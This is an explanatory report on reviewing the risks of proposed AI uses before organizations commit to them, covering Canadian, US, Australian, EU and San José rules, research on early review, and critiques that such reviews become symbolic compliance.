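# Reviewing the risks of AI uses at the proposal stage: does it prevent harmful deployments?

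## What an early risk review is and when rules require one

An early risk review is an assessment of the harm that a proposed use of artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Staff carry it out before their organization commits money to buying or building anything. National governments, cities and some companies now want some sort of risk assessment from employees who propose an AI *use case*, meaning a specific purpose for an AI system, such as ranking job applicants or sorting benefit claims. The *proposal stage* is the time between someone suggesting a use case and the organization committing money to it. The reasoning behind early review is that people who look for risks at this stage can stop or redesign a harmful system while doing so is still cheap, but whether this works is an empirical question.

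Early risk review raises three separate questions: whether staff do the review, whether it changes anyone's decisions, and whether fewer people come to harm as a result. An answer to one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a department can complete every form on time without changing anything, or change many designs without making anyone safer.

### What can still change at each stage

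The timing of a review matters because a project gains knowledge but loses options as it proceeds. Suppose a benefits office has a backlog, and a manager thinks a model could sort incoming claims so that the most urgent ones reach a caseworker first. At the idea stage, every choice is still open, including whether to use AI. Temporary staff or a shorter claim form might clear the backlog just as well. Canada's federal risk questionnaire includes questions about whether the team considered non-automated processes and about the consequence of not deploying the system (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). A team can answer these questions freely only while it has little to lose from the answers.

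Once the manager writes the idea up as a proposal, the office has a purpose, a rough list of the people affected and a guess at the data it would use, but no contract or code yet. A reviewer can narrow the purpose, exclude a group of claimants, bar the model from rejecting anyone, or refuse the proposal outright, and the office loses only a few weeks' work.

Procurement or building comes next. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is binding on Canadian federal departments, a department that uses proprietary software must ensure the government keeps the right to test it and to let outside auditors examine it. The best time to secure that right is during contract negotiation, because a department that asks later has to depend on the vendor's goodwill or pay. Writing as director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) likewise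 told US agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in and stop vendors from training their commercial products on government data without permission.

During testing, the team can first measure how often the model misjudges urgency and whether it does so more often for some groups of claimants. The team can retrain the model, drop an input or move a threshold, but it can seldom change the product fundamentally. A *pilot*, a limited trial of a working system in real conditions before full deployment, provides information that no test set contains, mostly about how caseworkers and claimants behave. The office can still withdraw the tool during the pilot, but some real claims have already gone through it.

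After deployment, the office can adjust the tool's settings, add a human check or switch it off. But by then it may have reassigned the people who used to sort claims by hand, so switching the tool off would not restore the old process. Monitoring may reveal that the model pushed certain claims to the back of the queue, but it will not undo the delay for someone whose payment arrived six weeks late.

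Early reviewers therefore have more power to change a project than later reviewers do, but they know less about it. Most of the disagreement over early review is about how much weight to give to that power and how much to give to the lack of knowledge.

### The parts of a review

Organizations use different names for the steps of a review, but the sequence is fairly standard. Staff first fill in an intake form describing the purpose, the data, the people affected and any vendor. A short screening called *triage* then sorts proposals by risk to decide which get a full review, since hardly any organization could fully review every simple tool, such as a spell-checker. For each proposal selected, someone writes a full assessment, usually an *impact assessment*, which is a structured account of whom the system may harm, how, and what the organization will do about it.

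Several kinds of impact assessment are in use, and they overlap. A *privacy impact assessment* (PIA) covers the handling of personal data. The *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) is the form of PIA that EU and UK law require. An *algorithmic impact assessment* (AIA) covers an automated or AI system as a whole, including matters a privacy officer might overlook, such as whether people can appeal a decision. "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" is also the name of the Canadian government's scored questionnaire.

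A reviewer, preferably someone with no stake in the project, then reads the assessment, and someone with authority approves the project, rejects it, or approves it with conditions. The review is a *gate* if the project may not continue until that person approves, and advice otherwise. Conditions might limit what the system does, or require a human check or a test on particular groups. The review should be repeated when the system or its use changes, because the earlier assessment is then of limited help.

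The privacy office of San José, California, applied this sequence to technology purchases that involve AI. The city was already using AI in traffic cameras and licence-plate readers when the office set up the review. The city shared the procedure as a template through the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies it launched in 2023. The City of San José's *AI Policy Manual* is an early version with marginal notes by city staff. The Digital Government Hub's later *AI Governance Handbook* keeps the same seven steps.

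The review begins when a department submits a purchase request for technology that involves AI, or when a vendor updates a product the agency already has. The purchasing officer uses a checklist that asks whether the product turns data into predictions, advice or decisions, whether it replaces or assists a person's judgment, and whether the vendor advertises it with words like "adaptive" or "personalized". One yes is enough to treat the product as a possible AI system. The test is crude, but even an officer who knows nothing about machine learning can apply it.

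The template triages AI uses by whether the people affected can opt out and how severe the potential harm is. Severity depends on the type of output, the level of human oversight, the area of life concerned, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. A predictive policing system always needs a review, while video recommendations on a city's YouTube channel may not. For cases in between, the City of San José leaves much to judgment. For example, a chatbot that explains how to apply for welfare programs may be medium or high risk, depending on context. When the level is unclear, the rule of thumb is to assume the higher one and do the full review.

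The full review needs two documents. The department that wants the system fills in an AIA form, with questions on why it chose automation, what other approaches it considered, what could go wrong if the system is inaccurate, and who has the authority to stop it. The vendor fills in a fact sheet on the system's training and test data, performance, bias, and the conditions in which it works poorly. If the risk or the public interest is high enough, the agency also consults residents. The chief AI officer and the cybersecurity office then approve the proposal, reject it, or send it back for revision, and a risky case may go to the city council. Conditions for the riskier systems go into a "data usage protocol", which includes lists of authorized and prohibited uses. The agency publishes the paperwork in an online inventory, and the department reports on the system once a year, typically in a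 page or two.

Large public purchases usually start with a request for proposals, an open invitation for vendors to bid. Departments are supposed to check for an AI component before they issue one, but the vendor's fact sheet arrives only with the bids, so the agency reviews the use case first and the product later. A review triggered by purchasing also misses tools that nobody has to buy, such as free online ones. The template does include a warning that outside consultants may be using AI on an agency's behalf.

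### The moment each rule fixes

San José's procedure is a local one. The national and European rules that bind far more organizations mostly fix a later moment, though they differ in how much they want done along the way. (Whether anybody obeys them is a separate matter.)

Australia comes closest to early review. Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements, federal agencies must screen every new AI use case during the design phase, while they are developing requirements, to see whether it falls within the government's AI policy. This screening is a form of triage, and because agencies normally write requirements before they buy, it will often happen before a purchase. If the use case falls within the policy, the agency must start a full impact assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply the agreed measures before deployment. High-risk use cases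 must also be governed by a board or senior executive and, once in operation, reviewed at least every twelve months.

Australia's current policy took effect in December 2025. Agencies have a year from then, until December 2026, to begin assessing new use cases, and until 30 April 2027 for existing ones they have not yet assessed.

Canada's older directive took effect on 1 April 2019, with compliance due a year later, and the government most recently amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Under the directive's April 2023 wording, the responsible official must complete the AIA and release the results before the system goes into production. Under the guidance for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which is stricter about when to start, a team should complete the questionnaire at the beginning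 of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers match the system it built.

Canadian departments do have to consult their legal services about a system before they develop or buy it, beginning at the concept stage. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) adds that before adopting AI, departments must consult their privacy, security, legal, data ethics and equity teams to find out which assessments they need. So the lawyers should review the claims-sorting tool while it is still an idea. The scored risk assessment can wait until design work starts, which for a bought system may be after the contract is signed.

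The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has a different trigger. Under Article 35, an organization must carry out a DPIA "prior to the processing" of personal data when the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Training a model on real people's records counts as processing, so an office that wants to build its claims-sorting tool from past claims may need a DPIA before its engineers first load the data, well before deployment. Buying software does not count as processing, so an office that buys a finished product needs a DPIA only before it enters claimants' data.

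Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organizations to do a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they first deploy a high-risk system, a category that includes AI for deciding who gets public benefits. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Parliament endorsed the package of amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new date for free-standing high-risk systems, the sort a benefits office would use, is 2 December 2027.

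In the United States, Vought's memo M-25-21 of 3 April 2025 requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy *high-impact AI*. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Someone in the agency who took no part in the development must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow this and the memo's other minimum practices. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

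Under the memo, an agency can avoid the assessment in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. People involved in the pilot must be able to opt out where possible. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement in writing, on the ground that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The pilot exemption matters more for timing, because a US agency could use the claims-sorting tool on a limited number of real claims before it had to finish an impact assessment.

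None of these five rules requires an organization to finish a risk assessment before it signs a contract. Their hard deadlines fall just before the system starts to affect people or, under the GDPR, just before anyone processes personal data. Much of what is called early review is therefore pre-deployment review with encouragement to start sooner. An agency that complied with one of these rules may have done the assessment at the proposal stage or in the week before launch, so compliance alone is not evidence of early review.

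### A worked example: Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's method is unusual in that it turns a description of a system into a number that determines which duties apply. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only support a decision, so the claims-sorting tool would come under it even if caseworkers made every final decision.

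The questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth at most 169 points. Most of the points lie in two areas, the data (55) and the impact on people (52); the rest are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A further 41 questions on mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage the risks, are worth at most 77 points. The tool converts the risk points into a percentage, the raw impact score, and assigns one of four levels:

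| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A department gets a 15% deduction from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and no deduction otherwise.

If the claims-sorting tool has a raw score of 54%, or about 91 of the 169 points, it is at Level III. The department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to earn the deduction, which would lower the score to 45.9% (0.85 × 54) and move the tool to Level II. (Reading the rule as a deduction of fifteen percentage points gives 39%, which is also Level II.) With 61 mitigation points, the tool would keep its 54% score and stay at Level III.

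The deduction can only change the level of a system whose raw score is just above a boundary. To drop from Level III to Level II, a system needs a raw score between 51% and about 58%. A tool with a raw score of 65% and flawless mitigation drops to roughly 55%, so it stays at Level III. The mitigation answers make no difference to the level of most systems, but for those in the narrow band above a boundary, a single mitigation point can change it.

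Under the directive's April 2023 wording, a department whose system drops from Level III to Level II no longer needs special approval to operate it, whereas Level III requires approval from the deputy head, the department's top official. Documentation on the system's design and functions is enough, without the staff training courses required at Level III. The system may also make decisions without direct human involvement, while at Level III a human must make the final decision. The department also no longer has to publish a plain-language account of how the system works and what data trained it.

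The department must still tell claimants about the system in plain language. It must also still consult at least one outside expert, because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets the same minimum for both levels. The details may have changed since 2023. The amendments of June 2025 strengthened senior-level accountability, and the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) widened training duties to cover everyone who develops, uses or manages such a system.

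The rule on human decisions may make little difference while the tool only sorts claims, because caseworkers decide anyway. It would start to matter if the office later let the model reject claims by itself. The office would then have to update its AIA, and the new answers might well put the tool back at Level III.

A score of 54% would be high for this kind of tool, judging by two results the government has published. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool that prioritizes recalculations of benefit claims had a raw score of 27 points and was rated Level II. In another, a tool for managing benefits workload had 30 points and was rated Level I. The tool with the higher score got the lower level, presumably because the two departments used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores. Raw points are therefore not much use for comparing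 systems across years.

Teams using this method are told to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. Many answers are unknown at the start of design. A team that has not picked a product cannot say whether the algorithm will be a trade secret or hard to explain, so it scores both problems as absent. The same rule gives few points for unknown safeguards, which works against the team, so it is hard to say whether an early score will be too high or too low overall. But mitigation does not lower the level of a system whose raw score is well clear of the boundaries between levels, and for such a system the unknowns can only make the early level too low.

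The wording of several questions also changes between stages. At the design stage, the team states whether it *will* consult outside groups or test the system's performance across different groups of clients, and at the implementation stage it states whether it *has*. An early score therefore depends partly on intentions, and the department checks whether it followed through in the second round, before production. If the score has risen from 48% to 52% by then, the system needs the deputy head's approval after the department has already paid for it.

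## The case for reviewing at the proposal stage

The idea that an organization should deal with harm before it builds anything is older than the current rules on AI. Ann Cavoukian, who served as privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed a framework called *privacy by design* in the 1990s, according to the Benton Institute's *A Movement To Bake Online Privacy Into Modern Life, 'By Design'*. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario lists its seven principles, and three of them concern timing. An organization should be "proactive not reactive", preventing invasions of privacy instead of offering remedies afterwards. It should also embed privacy in the design of a system and secure personal data "end-to-end", from collection to destruction.

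But privacy by design is mostly advice on how to build a system. Another of its principles is "positive-sum, not zero-sum", meaning that designers should look for ways to have both privacy and full functionality. A designer who follows that advice will rarely conclude that a system should not exist.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute in New York, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) went further, proposing that public agencies review an automated decision system before they acquire it, while the public and elected officials can still stop it. The agency would disclose the system's purpose and reach, assess how it might harm people, and plan how outside researchers could examine it once it was running. The public would then comment, and could challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. They based this process on the environmental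 impact statements that US federal agencies write about proposed actions such as new highways.

Few supporters think early review is enough by itself. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to renew each assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024), a guide to judging early-stage proposals in health and human services, includes a warning that it does not replace monitoring. But supporters do claim that early review achieves something later checks cannot, and they give four arguments for this.

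### Refusing is still cheap

The benefits office loses far less money by refusing the claims-sorting tool as a proposal than by cancelling it just before launch, but it is not obvious that this protects anyone, since either decision would spare the same claimants. Launching the tool would not recover the money already spent, so if the tool would do more harm than good, an office that takes the harm seriously should be as willing to cancel it on the last day as on the first.

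The argument is stronger for changes than for refusals. Suppose the tool will push claimants with poor English to the back of the queue. In this invented example, the office could prevent this for $10,000 by changing its requirements now, or for $200,000 by having the vendor rebuild the product after delivery. If the office puts the harm at $50,000, it could rationally pay for the early change but not the late one, so the harm would remain if the problem were found only after delivery.

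How much harm early review prevents in this way depends on how steeply the cost of changes rises, and the best-known figures come from software engineering, not AI. A mistaken refusal also does harm that no budget records and nobody complains about, because the system was never built. If the tool would have sped up emergency payments by a week, for example, refusing it makes people wait that much longer for their money.

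### Some flaws lie in the choice of problem

A more ambitious argument is that some systems are a mistake from the moment someone defines the task, and that testing or tuning can't fix them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes this case against one large class of systems. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. One example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The claims-sorting tool would belong to this class if it predicted which claimants were about to fall into hardship, but not if it imitated how caseworkers had ranked past claims.

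Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences for people, in areas such as bail, child protection, hiring and lending. They argue that seven flaws recur across the class:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make them likelier to reoffend |
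| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | A health tool predicted the cost of patients' care in place of their need for it |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some areas using one pretrial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS with 137 |
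| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot give both the same rate of false alarms |
| Proper appeals use up the promised savings | None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision |
| People adapt to the score | Job applicants stuff their résumés with keywords |

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, across all 56 combinations. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before proceeding, and they supply 27 questions for that purpose. In the 2023 draft, they call the whole class "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they argue more mildly that a set of concerns causes these systems to fail on their own terms.

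One of their examples is a proposal to allocate donor kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Under that rule, a patient whose kidneys failed young would be more likely to get a new one, so patients would have less reason to look after the kidneys they had. People saw this problem without having to put the rule into use, and the proposal failed partly because of it.

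But the claim that later fixes cannot help is weakened by the remedies Wang and colleagues suggest, which include simpler models that people can inspect, methods that estimate the effect of a decision, and lotteries among qualified candidates. They argue that each remedy turns the system into something else. A team could still make that switch late in a project, so the cost of switching late still matters.

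The list of flaws also does not separate good proposals from bad ones, since every system Wang and colleagues examined had all seven to some degree. They accept that a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday belongs to the same class but does little damage. A reviewer therefore also has to judge the stakes and whether people have any choice about being scored.

Much of their evidence also comes from systems already in use. For instance, the health software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63 in 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool. A reviewer of a hospital's proposal to buy it could have known that such tools often perform worse than claimed, but not how much worse this one would perform.

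Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) make a similar case about US public agencies in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, arguing that many tools failed because of decisions made at the idea stage. A developer at one agency told them that managers had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer's team tried to talk the managers out of it. The team could see from the request alone that the model would produce more referrals than anyone could investigate, many of them false, and that an investigation is a serious intrusion for an innocent person.

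Other failures are harder to trace to the proposal stage. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system for over two years before realizing that more than 90% of its accusations were false. A reviewer might have objected to the proposal, but testing the system on old cases might also have exposed the error rate. Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers who work backwards from failures will usually find an early decision to blame, and they seldom check how many successful projects began with the same sort of decision.

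If the problem may be the wrong one, officials should first decide whether to use AI at all. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue for deciding this first in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo to US state governments. They think too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and go straight to how to introduce it. They also cite a survey in which 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available by 2024. In those agencies, asking whether to use AI would come too late for some systems, unless officials are also willing to ask it about tools they already have.

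### Later refusal gets harder

According to the lock-in argument, organizations are less willing to cancel a bad project on the last day than on the first. If this is right, it fills the gap in the argument that an organization loses little by refusing a project at the proposal stage.

Contracts are one cause, since an agency has less bargaining power once it has signed. Reisman and colleagues want agencies, before signing, to challenge trade-secrecy claims that would block outside review. Sunk costs are another, because people tend to continue with something they have paid for even when stopping would be wiser. Careers may matter too, since a manager who promised the deputy minister a faster service will be reluctant to report that the tool should be scrapped.

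All of this is plausible, but supporters tend to assert it without measuring it. Kawakami and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that teams become reluctant to explore alternatives once they have invested in an idea. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, also cite earlier work for the claim that organizational momentum and technical commitments make big changes costly or unlikely. Their own study evaluated a toolkit of cards and maps that help designers think about harm. They surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12, who found the toolkit clear and valuable, but the study did not test whether projects become harder to stop. The claim about careers rests mostly on common sense about how offices work.

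Organizations do sometimes drop AI tools late. Kawakami and colleagues note that many public agencies have done so after spending heavily on them. Oregon withdrew a tool for screening child-welfare cases after researchers criticized a similar one in Pennsylvania. New Orleans let its agreement with the data company Palantir lapse in 2018, about six years after it began, when journalists had revealed that the police were using the company's software to predict crime. Palantir had supplied the software for free, so the city had little money to write off, which may have made it easier to leave. Lock-in is therefore not absolute, but we can't tell from these cases how strong it is, because nobody has a matching list of harmful systems that stayed in place because they were too awkward to remove.

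The argument also favours early review only if the organization is still uncommitted when the proposal arrives. If a minister has already announced the tool, or a chief executive has told investors about it, the organization is locked in before the review starts. Early approval can add to that commitment, because officials who signed off on a proposal have a reason to defend it later.

### The people affected can still alter the purpose

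The last argument is that early review gives the people affected more influence. While the claims-sorting tool is only an idea, claimants might persuade the office to use the model for something else, such as finding people who have never claimed money they are owed. Once the tool exists, they can do little more than comment on its settings. A community advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies tend to put off involving the public, so that "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created".

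Kawakami and colleagues produced a guidebook to try to start that conversation sooner. Over eight months in 2022 and 2023, they worked with 32 people from four US public agencies and three advocacy groups, plus some social work students. Seven were agency leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. The guidebook contains 132 questions on goals, social and legal matters, data, and governance. One of them is what new problems the tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly.

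A facilitator chooses the topics and the people, and the group discusses some of the questions in a workshop. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation and the main arguments against it. The agency publishes the report and invites the public to respond. The first version of the process required the group to agree before a project could go ahead, but participants said this was impractical, so the guidebook does not require it.

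The guidebook emphasizes participation, but it is for conversations among an agency's own staff. The public is involved mainly at the end, when there is already a recommendation to defend. Even the staff may not speak freely. One frontline worker suggested that social workers meet separately first, because some would find it daunting to raise concerns in front of everyone.

The guidebook also had no track record when Kawakami and colleagues described it. They called the published version a work in progress, and the agencies planned to pilot it. Four of the 19 agencies the researchers approached took part, so these four were probably keener on the idea than most.

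Inviting public comment does not guarantee that agencies will listen or that the right people will take part. Reisman and colleagues describe a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment did not predict that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. Reisman and colleagues offer this as a reason for public comment on AI systems, but by their own account the environmental process already lets the public take part. The argument therefore requires agencies both to consult early and to change their plans in response.

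### Four teams choosing among AI ideas

All four arguments depend on people being able to judge an AI idea from a description. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) watched professionals try to do this in three "design experiments", which are deliberate steps that designers take to understand a situation. They distinguish these from scientific experiments.

The first was a search for existing ways to choose among many options, such as voting with sticky dots or plotting projects by effort and impact. Jung and colleagues concluded that a team should compare several ideas side by side, weighing financial, technical, ethical and user-acceptance risks together, and that this should take no more than two hours for 10 to 20 ideas.

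In the second, they built the materials and refined them in 13 formal pilot tests, largely with students. Because people in the pilots struggled to evaluate vague ideas, the materials include a one-page "concept card" that describes what the system does, what data it needs, who pays for it, who runs it, who uses it, and who else it affects. Each person also gets a sheet of 15 questions to answer high, medium or low, such as how much revenue the idea would bring in, how severe its errors would be, and how likely it is to harm someone. The team then places each idea on a grid of risk against benefit.

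For the third experiment, Jung and colleagues recruited 15 people in the US with at least two years' experience of AI innovation, including designers, data scientists, engineers and product managers. The recruitment material did not mention ethics. The participants split into four teams of three or four, met online for 90 minutes, and played employees of a fictional education company. Each team assessed six ideas that the researchers had prepared: a system to evaluate teachers, a career adviser, a programming tutor, an essay grader, a camera system to catch cheating in exams, and a story-writing app for children.

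All four teams rated the teacher evaluation and the exam cameras high in risk and low in benefit. They mostly rated the career adviser and the programming tutor low in risk and high in benefit. Teams agreed quickly about risks but argued at length about benefits, often asking who would receive them. They also tried to improve weaker ideas, for example by turning the essay grader into an aid for teachers that would show sample essays without giving marks.

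Jung and colleagues report that teams rejected some ideas primarily on ethical grounds, with teacher evaluation as the main example. Participants thought school administrators, who would be paying, might benefit a good deal, but decided that the risk to teachers outweighed this. The same teams also expected teachers to resist the system, doubted that it would work, and thought it would cost too much to run. For the exam cameras, they worried about privacy and false accusations, but also about whether software could tell cheating from nervousness. Because the teams had practical objections as well, it is hard to know whether ethical objections alone would have led them to reject a harmful system that was cheap, accurate and profitable.

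The study cannot show how organizations decide what to fund, because no money was at stake, no bosses were present, and no participants were defending their own ideas. The researchers drew on a database of AI incidents for the riskier ideas, so some of the dangers were already well known. No comparison group discussed the same ideas without the cards and grids, so the method may have contributed little to the agreement between teams. Nobody built the six systems, so that agreement is the only evidence that the teams were right, and they could all have been wrong about the career adviser.

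The interviews after the workshops are probably better evidence about real decisions, and they are discouraging. Most participants had no part in choosing which new products their employers made. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode the final decision in favour of ambitious, high-risk ideas. Participants mostly lacked the authority to stop a bad idea at work, even though they could spot one in under half an hour.

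### What the evidence has to settle

The case for early review therefore comes down to several questions of fact:

- How much more does it cost to change an AI system late than early?
- Can reviewers tell from a proposal which systems will cause harm, without also turning away useful ones?
- Do organizations become less willing to stop a harmful project as they spend money on it, and are they still open to refusing it when the proposal arrives?
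- When the people affected object early, do organizations change the purpose of the system?
- Do the people who control the budget act on what reviewers tell them?

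## The case that required early review becomes a formality

Some critics think organizations will turn a required review of harms into paperwork that doesn't change their plans, so the people who control the budget will learn little from it. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Researchers call it *symbolic compliance*, which means following a rule's procedures without serving its purpose. The theory behind the prediction comes mostly from research on job discrimination, not AI.

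### How a procedure becomes proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work but doesn't specify how employers must comply. Edelman described a six-stage cycle, which Selbst (2021) applied to AI in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*.

The cycle starts with a vague law. Lawyers and personnel staff present the law to managers as a risk, mainly of lawsuits. Employers respond by creating grievance offices, policies and training courses, which spread from firm to firm. Managers then adapt the law's ideas to their business, for instance by talking about the benefits of diversity when the law is about discrimination. In disputes, employees and lawyers begin to argue about the procedures. Finally, judges accept the procedures as evidence that the employer obeyed the law, even if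 discrimination continued. By then, employers have largely decided what the law means. According to Hetzler's review of the 2016 book *Working Law*, Edelman called employers' diversity programs "little more than cosmetic compliance" in the book.

The evidence is strongest for the last stage. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe. Using the same data, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a procedure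 without examining whether it worked. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

These results do not prove that the procedures decided the cases. A judge who already thought the employer should win might have mentioned the grievance office to support the ruling. But the finding about things nobody can observe is a bad sign for early review, because the system a proposal describes does not exist yet.

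Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a similar process in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot recheck everything an organization does, so they check whether it has a system of internal controls. The organization then learns to produce records that are easy to audit. An auditor of AI reviews could confirm in minutes that every use case has a signed assessment on file, but might need weeks to find out whether one of them was right.

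The theory has also been applied to privacy law, where many of today's AI reviews have their roots. Selbst reports that the legal scholar Ari Waldman did fieldwork among privacy staff and engineers and found that companies hollow out privacy duties in much the way Edelman described. Waldman also found that companies took data security more seriously than their customers' privacy, because they could see more clearly how security affected profits.

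The theory does not automatically apply to a benefits office, which makes no profits and whose AI assessments a judge may never read. Selbst's argument is about private firms, though he notes that public agencies also reinterpret policies to suit their main mission. A reviewer in a benefits office who wants managers to listen might describe an unfair queue as a source of extra appeals. A minister under criticism could cite a completed assessment as proof that the office had been careful, much as an employer cites a grievance office.

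### Who defines an impact, and who can demand changes

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), by researchers at Data & Society, an institute in New York, looks at impact assessments for the environment, human rights, privacy and public budgets to see what AI assessments might inherit from them. It distinguishes an impact, which an assessor measures, from the harm a person suffers. For example, a hiring algorithm might make more errors for women than for men. The difference in error rates is the impact, and the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job.

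The office might measure how many claims the claims-sorting tool puts in the wrong order, but that error rate doesn't measure how much each error harms a claimant. A claimant without savings who waits six weeks because of an error may fall behind on rent. A system can also do harm while working as its designers intended. For example, an accurate facial recognition system may discourage people from joining a protest, and a form with questions only about accuracy would not identify that harm.

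Metcalf, Moss and colleagues give a more serious example in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). In 2018, Facebook commissioned a consulting firm to assess the company's effects on human rights in Myanmar, from which about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. Critics accused Facebook of playing a key part in the conflict by letting hate speech spread. The consultants followed the standard list of human rights and found effects on security, privacy and freedom of expression, but did not mention the refugee crisis.

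The Myanmar assessment came after the violence, so it is not an example of a failed early review. Facebook did remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military in response to the assessment and to public pressure. But the assessment shows that assessors can follow an accepted method and still leave out the harm that people care about most.

Metcalf and colleagues use a definition of accountability that requires an *actor*, who explains what a system does, and a *forum*, which judges the explanation and can demand changes. When an organization acts as its own forum, it can gradually set its own standards, and may end up doing the assessment only to show that it did one. Most official AI reviews carry this risk. In Canada and the United States, for example, the official who accepts a system's risks usually works for the department that wants the system.

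Even an honest assessment may change nothing. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that assessing impacts does not necessarily mean addressing harms. They also acknowledge that there was little evidence on whether AI assessments would work. The Data & Society papers are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

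### Why regulators cannot simply demand the truth

Selbst explains that it is hard for a regulator to prevent this by demanding better assessments. The developer of an AI system knows things about it that the regulator does not, so the regulator needs the developer's cooperation. A fine for failing to submit an assessment ensures that the developer submits one, but not that it is good.

Publishing the assessments would let outsiders check companies' answers. But companies have a reason to keep an assessment vague if they expect competitors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers to read it. They may say more to the regulator if the assessment stays confidential, but then the public cannot tell whether the regulator has become too friendly with them.

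Precise standards would leave less room for reinterpretation, but they would also encourage companies to aim for the minimum. Regulators also do not yet know enough to write good standards for every system. As a compromise, Selbst proposes specifying some minimum outcomes and staying flexible about the rest.

Even a law with clear goals can end up as a set of procedures. The National Environmental Policy Act, which created environmental impact statements, includes forceful language about protecting nature. But the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the act was essentially procedural, so an agency can go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly considered the damage. An AI law modelled on these statements, as Reisman and colleagues proposed, could have the same weakness.

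The format of the questions also involves a trade-off. Selbst criticizes Canada's questionnaire for relying on fixed answers. A team that answers "yes" when asked whether its system uses personal information has not explained why it chose those data, or whether they make the results more or less fair. Selbst would ask teams to describe their data sources, their reasons and the effects they expect. A careful reviewer would learn much more from these descriptions, but a hurried team can answer in generalities, and a department cannot easily score written answers.

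Selbst concludes that assessments will improve designs only in organizations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". This is a serious problem for supporters of early review, because the organizations most likely to build something harmful may be the ones that treat the review as a chore.

Selbst still favours requiring assessments, because they also create a record. If a rejected job applicant sues an employer over a biased hiring algorithm, the court may need to know whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory one, and why it didn't. At present the employer has little reason to test alternatives or explain its choice in writing, so the applicant may have no evidence. An assessment written before the system was built would supply some.

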